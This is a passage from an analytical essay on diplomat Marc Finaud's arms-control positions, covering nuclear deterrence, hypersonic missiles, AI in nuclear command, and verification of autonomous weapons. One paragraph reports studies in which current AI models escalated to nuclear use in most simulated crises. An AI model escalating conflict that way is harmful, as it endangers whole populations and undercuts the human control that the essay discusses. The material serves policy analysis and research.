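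Finaud has described the same movement between forums. In an article summarised in *Un Special June 2018*, he wrote that two decades of paralysis in the Conference on Disarmament had led states to seek other venues for new initiatives. He wanted to revive Geneva's role, though, and did not recommend abandoning its institutions. When Swissinfo asked observers about the Conference, Richard Lennane of the Geneva Disarmament Platform wanted to scrap it and start again, while Finaud thought Switzerland could use its diplomatic skill and weight to help. The Conference is separate from the CCW but has the same consensus rule.

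Finaud's history of arms control also gives a reason to include the military powers in negotiations. In the 2021 podcast he said the Non-Proliferation Treaty could not have existed without a basic understanding between Washington and Moscow. The ban on biological weapons followed President Nixon's 1969 decision to end the American offensive programme, and the chemical weapons talks stalled at times until the two powers reached a deal. By that account, the humanitarian route works best for weapons the powers can do without, while progress on weapons they value starts with the powers themselves.

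He also argued that states can reach agreement despite international tension. He said that most arms control treaties date from tense periods, and gave the example of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which states adopted in 1968, during the Vietnam War and in the same year as the invasion of Czechoslovakia. The example is weaker than it sounds, because Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia seven weeks after the treaty opened for signature, and the invasion delayed the US Senate's approval of it.

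The choice depends mainly on whether a ban influences states that refuse to join, and the evidence is mixed. The last American maker of cluster bombs, Textron, stopped producing them in 2016, although the United States had never signed the treaty banning them. In 2023, however, the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine, and in 2024 it approved sending anti-personnel mines. Lithuania left the cluster munition treaty in March 2025, and later that year the Baltic states, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide for campaigners, acknowledges a difficult environment and growing disregard for international law.

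Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* warns against a "ban or bust" approach, and states do have other options. A group of willing states could write a treaty under majority rule while the CCW continues until 2028. The treaty would not bind Russia, the United States or Israel, but its members could agree on what human control requires, and their armies would have to buy and use weapons accordingly. Many of these states fight alongside American forces in NATO or other coalitions. The cluster munition treaty allows its members to take part in joint operations with states outside it, a concession that helped close allies of the United States to join. Negotiators on autonomous weapons would face demands for the same concession, which would be harder to grant if the allies shared the software that selects targets.

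## Nuclear deterrence, new technology and verification

Most of Finaud's writing about new military technology concerns nuclear forces. In his 2018 paper for the Geneva Academy, he first made the humanitarian case against nuclear weapons. He then argued that readers who judge weapons only by the security they provide should also want to be rid of nuclear weapons, because changes in doctrine and technology make their use "more likely if not inevitable".

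Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after suffering a nuclear attack. If both sides have it, neither gains by striking first. Finaud thinks governments are undermining this balance through the weapons they build and their plans for using them.

### How nuclear use becomes more likely

About 1,900 nuclear weapons were on high alert when Finaud wrote, ready for use within 15 minutes. Governments keep weapons ready so they can launch them before incoming missiles arrive, which leaves leaders only minutes to decide whether a warning is genuine. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, as Horowitz (2026) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. High alert leaves little time to catch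 any errors that newer technology introduces, although it dates from the Cold War and so cannot explain a recent rise in risk.

Finaud also worries about warheads with a lower explosive yield, because a leader may be readier to use a smaller weapon and he doubts that a limited strike would stay limited. Supporters of low-yield weapons argue that they make nuclear use less likely. An enemy may not believe a threat to answer a small nuclear strike with an enormous one, and smaller warheads make the threat credible. No nuclear war has tested either view. Kimball, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, agrees with Finaud that the major powers want "more usable" weapons. The French missiles that Finaud criticised in 2026 don't fit this trend, since by his account their warheads yield 300 kilotons, 20 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

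Finaud also wrote that cruise missiles, which are harder to detect and intercept, are increasingly replacing ballistic missiles. This overstates the change, because the nuclear powers are still building new ballistic missiles, including the French M51.3, which he mentions in his 2026 article.

A government could also mistake a conventional missile for a nuclear one, because radar can track a missile but can't show what its warhead contains. The government might then answer a non-nuclear strike with nuclear weapons. This is one of Finaud's strongest points, because deterrence works by influencing an enemy's intentions and offers no protection against a mistake.

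Finaud bases his discussion of cyberattacks against command systems on two works from 2018, Andrew Futter's book *Hacking the Bomb* and a Chatham House report by Beyza Unal. An intruder could create a false warning or cut leaders off from their forces. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) lists other dangers that American and Chinese experts have since identified. For example, an attack on a network with both civilian and military users might unintentionally disrupt nuclear operations, or a third party might stage an attack to provoke a war.

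Finaud added that military doctrines now allow a nuclear response to conventional, chemical, biological and cyber attacks. Events since 2018 support this. Russia's revised doctrine of November 2024 covers aggression by a non-nuclear state with the support of a nuclear one, and North Korea's 2022 law allows pre-emptive use. In a 2019 speech summarised by EFSAS, he said the arms race between China, India and Pakistan was also lowering the threshold for nuclear war.

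### Hypersonic missiles

Hypersonic missiles travel at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight. They include glide vehicles, which a rocket carries up and releases, and powered cruise missiles. Ifri's *Hypersonic Weapons* (2021) describes both as new symbols of military power that could revive an arms race.

Finaud has returned to the subject of hypersonic missiles several times. According to the GCSP's list of his publications, he wrote an article for IDN in August 2018 whose French title calls hypersonic missiles and deterrence a "dangerous game of poker". He also wrote the seven-page chapter on these missiles in the volume on new technologies that IDN published in French and English in November 2021. The volume's English title refers to nuclear strategy, while the French title refers to military strategy in general. Finaud wrote only the chapter on missiles,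 so the volume does not show his views on other technologies.

In the 2018 paper, as in the 2026 article, Finaud argues that missiles able to evade defences encourage a first strike. But a first strike makes sense only if it destroys the forces that would retaliate, and speed doesn't help an attacker find a submarine. Evading defences also helps the victim of an attack to retaliate, so hypersonic missiles could reassure a state that fears its enemy's missile shield. *Hypersonic missiles* (Maitre and Delory, 2023) reports a view that these weapons are more an evolution than a revolution and may not deeply alter the strategic balance. Finaud's argument about the risk of error is stronger. When a missile can change course, the government under attack can't be sure of its target until late in its flight, and may not know whether its warhead is nuclear.

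### What Finaud takes from Ward Wilson

The broader case against deterrence in the 2018 paper comes from Ward Wilson, an American writer whose *Five Myths about Nuclear Weapons* appeared in 2013. Finaud summarises Wilson's replies to five common beliefs:

1. The Soviet declaration of war, not Hiroshima, made Japan surrender.
2. Destroying cities does not win wars.
3. Deterrence has often failed. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973 although they knew it had nuclear weapons, and Saddam Hussein fired Scud missiles at Israel in 1991 despite American threats.
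4. The absence of a major war since 1945 does not prove that nuclear weapons kept the peace.
5. Nobody can disinvent a technology, but people abandon technologies that turn out to be of little use.

Finaud supports the third point with examples of politicians who would not have used nuclear weapons. Former French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing wrote that he would not have used them even if the Soviet Union had invaded France, and Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the British opposition, ruled out using them at all.

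Historians still dispute why Japan surrendered. Defenders of deterrence can also answer the example of 1973, since Egypt and Syria were trying to recover land that Israel had occupied in 1967. Nuclear weapons may protect a state's survival without protecting all the territory it holds. Wilson's fourth point, which Finaud returned to in 2024 as co-author of an article in *Le Monde*, is harder to answer, but it also counts against Finaud. If 80 years without nuclear war cannot show that deterrence works, they also cannot show how likely it is to fail, so his claim that nuclear use is becoming almost inevitable has no firmer statistical basis.

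Wilson's argument also partly conflicts with Finaud's list of dangers. Wilson calls nuclear weapons clumsy dinosaurs that no one has found a reason to use, while Finaud warns that governments are making them more usable. The two views are compatible if the main danger is an accident or a leader's misjudgement, since even a useless weapon can go off. They are harder to reconcile on low-yield warheads, which worry Finaud because a leader might find them useful.

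### AI in nuclear command

Finaud does not discuss AI in the 2018 paper, so IDN's unsigned action plan of April 2026 is the closest source for his side's position. IDN prepared the plan for a UN side event in New York, and Pressenza published it. IDN wants human control over nuclear use and a ban on "launch on algorithmic recommendation", in which a leader formally gives the order but is only approving a machine's recommendation. This ban would be hard to enforce because an outsider can't tell how much thought a leader gave to the recommendation.

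IDN also proposes keeping generative AI, and any other AI that is not robust, out of the critical functions of early warning and nuclear command until there are verifiable guarantees of its reliability, including its resistance to attack and the traceability of its decisions. It wants the nuclear powers to promise not to hack one another's warning and command systems, and to set up a permanent channel for reporting incidents. IDN also calls for independent research on how AI behaves in simulated nuclear crises, citing studies in which current models escalated in most simulations.

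The proposal closest to the debate on autonomous weapons is a UN code of conduct for military AI "with nuclear implications". It would cover AI in conventional weapons that could kill a country's leaders or destroy its means of retaliation. This is already a practical problem. Su and colleagues report that AI-guided Ukrainian drones hit Russian early-warning radar sites and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025. The drones carried no nuclear weapons, but Russia relies on those radars and bombers for nuclear deterrence.

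Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, gives another reason to look beyond the launch decision. Shanahan, a retired American general, saw no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. He was more concerned about AI in ordinary intelligence and surveillance, because leaders could become falsely confident in their picture of a crisis without knowing that AI had shaped it. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, argues that AI could also help prevent escalation if states used it in early-warning systems and understood the risks better.

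### Eliminating the risk or managing it

In October 2021 Finaud gave a lecture in Sion, Switzerland, on whether to manage nuclear risk or eliminate it. He favors elimination, and in his 2025 remarks in Geneva he supported an appeal to abolish nuclear weapons by 2045. IDN's plan has the same aim but starts with managing the risk. In the short term, IDN wants states to separate warheads from missiles and adopt a no-first-use policy, and it proposes the rules on AI and hacking for the same stage. Finaud's side therefore accepts risk reduction as a first step but objects when governments treat it as a substitute for disarmament.

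He made that objection to President Macron's speech of 2 March 2026. Macron announced an increase in France's warheads from an estimated 290 and kept the option of a single nuclear "warning" strike to restore deterrence. Finaud replied that such a strike would be the first use of nuclear weapons in the war and that a nuclear-armed enemy would retaliate. He also argued that leaders who plan for deterrence to fail do not trust it themselves. The first argument is better, because the French plan works only if the enemy backs down after a nuclear explosion. The second is weaker, because leaders can trust deterrence and still plan for its failure. Finaud sees the policy as a retreat from the doctrine of de Gaulle and Mitterrand, while Fried, in *What Has Really Changed in French Nuclear Doctrine*, sees it as a reinterpretation of that doctrine for new conditions.

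By contrast, Horowitz, a political scientist who served in the US Defense Department from 2022 to 2024, argues that states are more likely to use AI dangerously when they doubt their ability to retaliate. A government that fears losing its leaders and missiles in a first strike wants to react faster, and automation offers speed. The Soviet Union had this fear when it built Perimeter. By most accounts, if the system detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. A government that is confident in its submarines can wait for people to check the warning. Horowitz therefore expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting than the United States does.

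Horowitz also thinks the danger changes over time. When a technology is new, users tend to trust it too much and stop looking for its errors. After some failures, they may trust it too little and ignore a correct signal that a warning is false. With experience, their trust comes to match its performance. He acknowledges that there is not yet evidence to test these ideas on nuclear forces.

Horowitz's theory supports part of Finaud's case, because AI that can track submarines and mobile missiles would reduce states' confidence in their ability to retaliate and increase the pressure to automate. But if insecurity drives automation, new submarines and missiles that evade defences, which Finaud condemns, could make their owner less likely to automate. Deep cuts could also be dangerous if they left a state with a few vulnerable weapons. Finaud can answer that abolition would remove the problem,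 but states would have to pass through a stage of having few weapons to get there. IDN's plan for gradual, negotiated and verified reductions fits Horowitz's theory better than rapid unilateral cuts would.

### Current options for governing AI and nuclear weapons

SIPRI (March 2025) found that no dedicated framework governed the use of AI in nuclear weapons. Most existing commitments concern human control. The United States promised in 2022 to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control such decisions. Russia has no clear official position, although the commander of its missile forces has said that replacing humans in the decision is "currently impractical".

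Su and colleagues consider several next steps. Nuclear-armed states could identify which features of AI systems they find destabilising, set standards for testing, and open hotlines for incidents involving AI. They could also ban autonomous nuclear weapon systems while none is known to be in operation. The ban might have to cover every platform that can carry either nuclear or conventional arms, because a state could otherwise evade it by calling its system conventional.

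These measures would leave the arsenals in place, and some governments object for that reason. Su and colleagues report that officials from non-nuclear states feared a commitment to human control might legitimise a human decision to use nuclear weapons. Their doubts led the United States to omit the commitment from its 2023 declaration on military AI. Their concern is close to Finaud's position, but the omission removed a restraint that nuclear powers might have accepted.

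### Inspections and the Iran deal

Any of these agreements would work better if states could check compliance. Finaud has long favoured inspections. In the title of a paper he presented at SOAS in London in November 2013, he described on-site inspections as "a good assurance of compliance". The Arms Control Association is similarly measured, calling them "one imperfect tool". Inspectors can check evidence from satellites and other intelligence sources, and a government that is complying can use their visits to prove it.

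Finaud subtitled his 2016 appraisal of the Iran nuclear deal "Distrust and Verify", reversing Ronald Reagan's "trust, but verify". In *The Iran Deal*, written two days after the negotiators finished, Finaud (2015) had called the deal both a major achievement and a potential starting point. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was to monitor Iran's uranium ore processing for 25 years and limits on its enrichment programme for up to 20, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2015). This made cheating harder, because a secret stock of enriched uranium would have required a secret supply of ore and a secret plant to process it.

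A policy brief by the European Leadership Network and VERTIC, a verification research group, reported that the monitoring had worked as designed until Iran began to exceed the limits. Even then, Iran told the IAEA in advance and inspectors could observe what it did. Inspections could not prevent a political decision to leave the deal. When the United States withdrew in 2018, Finaud (2018) asked in *Whither the Iran Nuclear Deal after the Trump Exit?* whether the new policy might lead to military intervention. The United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2025, and IDN now writes of the deal's "demise" but still considers it a model for verification.

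### Counting uranium and checking software

The deal allowed Iran to hold up to 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in enrichment, enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent. Inspectors could measure the stock and compare it with the limit. In July 2019 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had exceeded the limit, and Iran did not dispute the finding.

An inspector has no physical quantity to measure on a drone such as the Kargu-2, because the difference between its manual and autonomous modes lies in its software. Few states would let inspectors read the code, since it would expose military secrets, and the owner could install a different version after the inspection. A test flight would not settle the matter either, because a drone that continues its attack after losing contact with its operator may be selecting a target through its software or flying to coordinates that a person entered before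 launch.

No title in Finaud's publication list links inspections with autonomy, and the contrast between uranium and software is an inference from his subjects, not an argument he is known to have made. In the 2026 article he praises another model, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which faces a problem closer to that of autonomy because many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses. The treaty it enforces bans them according to their purpose. Its inspectors can take samples and compare a factory's stocks with its records, but software leaves neither kind of evidence unless someone designs the system to keep a record.

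Horowitz accepts that the level of autonomy in a weapon "is not directly observable". Instead of inspections, he proposes that states notify one another about autonomous systems they deploy, under an agreement modelled on the 1972 US–Soviet accord on incidents at sea. Such an agreement could stop an accident from escalating, and it requires little trust because both sides want to avoid an unintended war. But it would not expose a state that lied, and Horowitz expects it to work best in peacetime.

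Su and colleagues suggest that national regulators set stricter testing standards for AI in nuclear-related weapons, even in classified programmes. Regulators could examine code that foreign inspectors would not see, but other governments would have to trust the regulators' findings, as they already do with the unverified reports that states file under the Arms Trade Treaty.

For nuclear weapons, states could avoid the software problem by banning all uncrewed aircraft and submarines that can carry them, because inspectors can see whether a bomber has a cockpit. This ban would be broader than the one Su and colleagues discuss, since it would include remotely flown aircraft. It would also require Russia to give up Poseidon, its planned nuclear-armed underwater drone. The same approach would not work for small conventional drones, which armies want because they have no crew.

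For those drones, the traceability that IDN demands of AI in nuclear command may be more useful. A weapon could record who or what selected each target, and investigators could examine the record after a disputed attack. Such records could have settled the dispute over Libya if the drones' users had kept them unaltered and handed them over.
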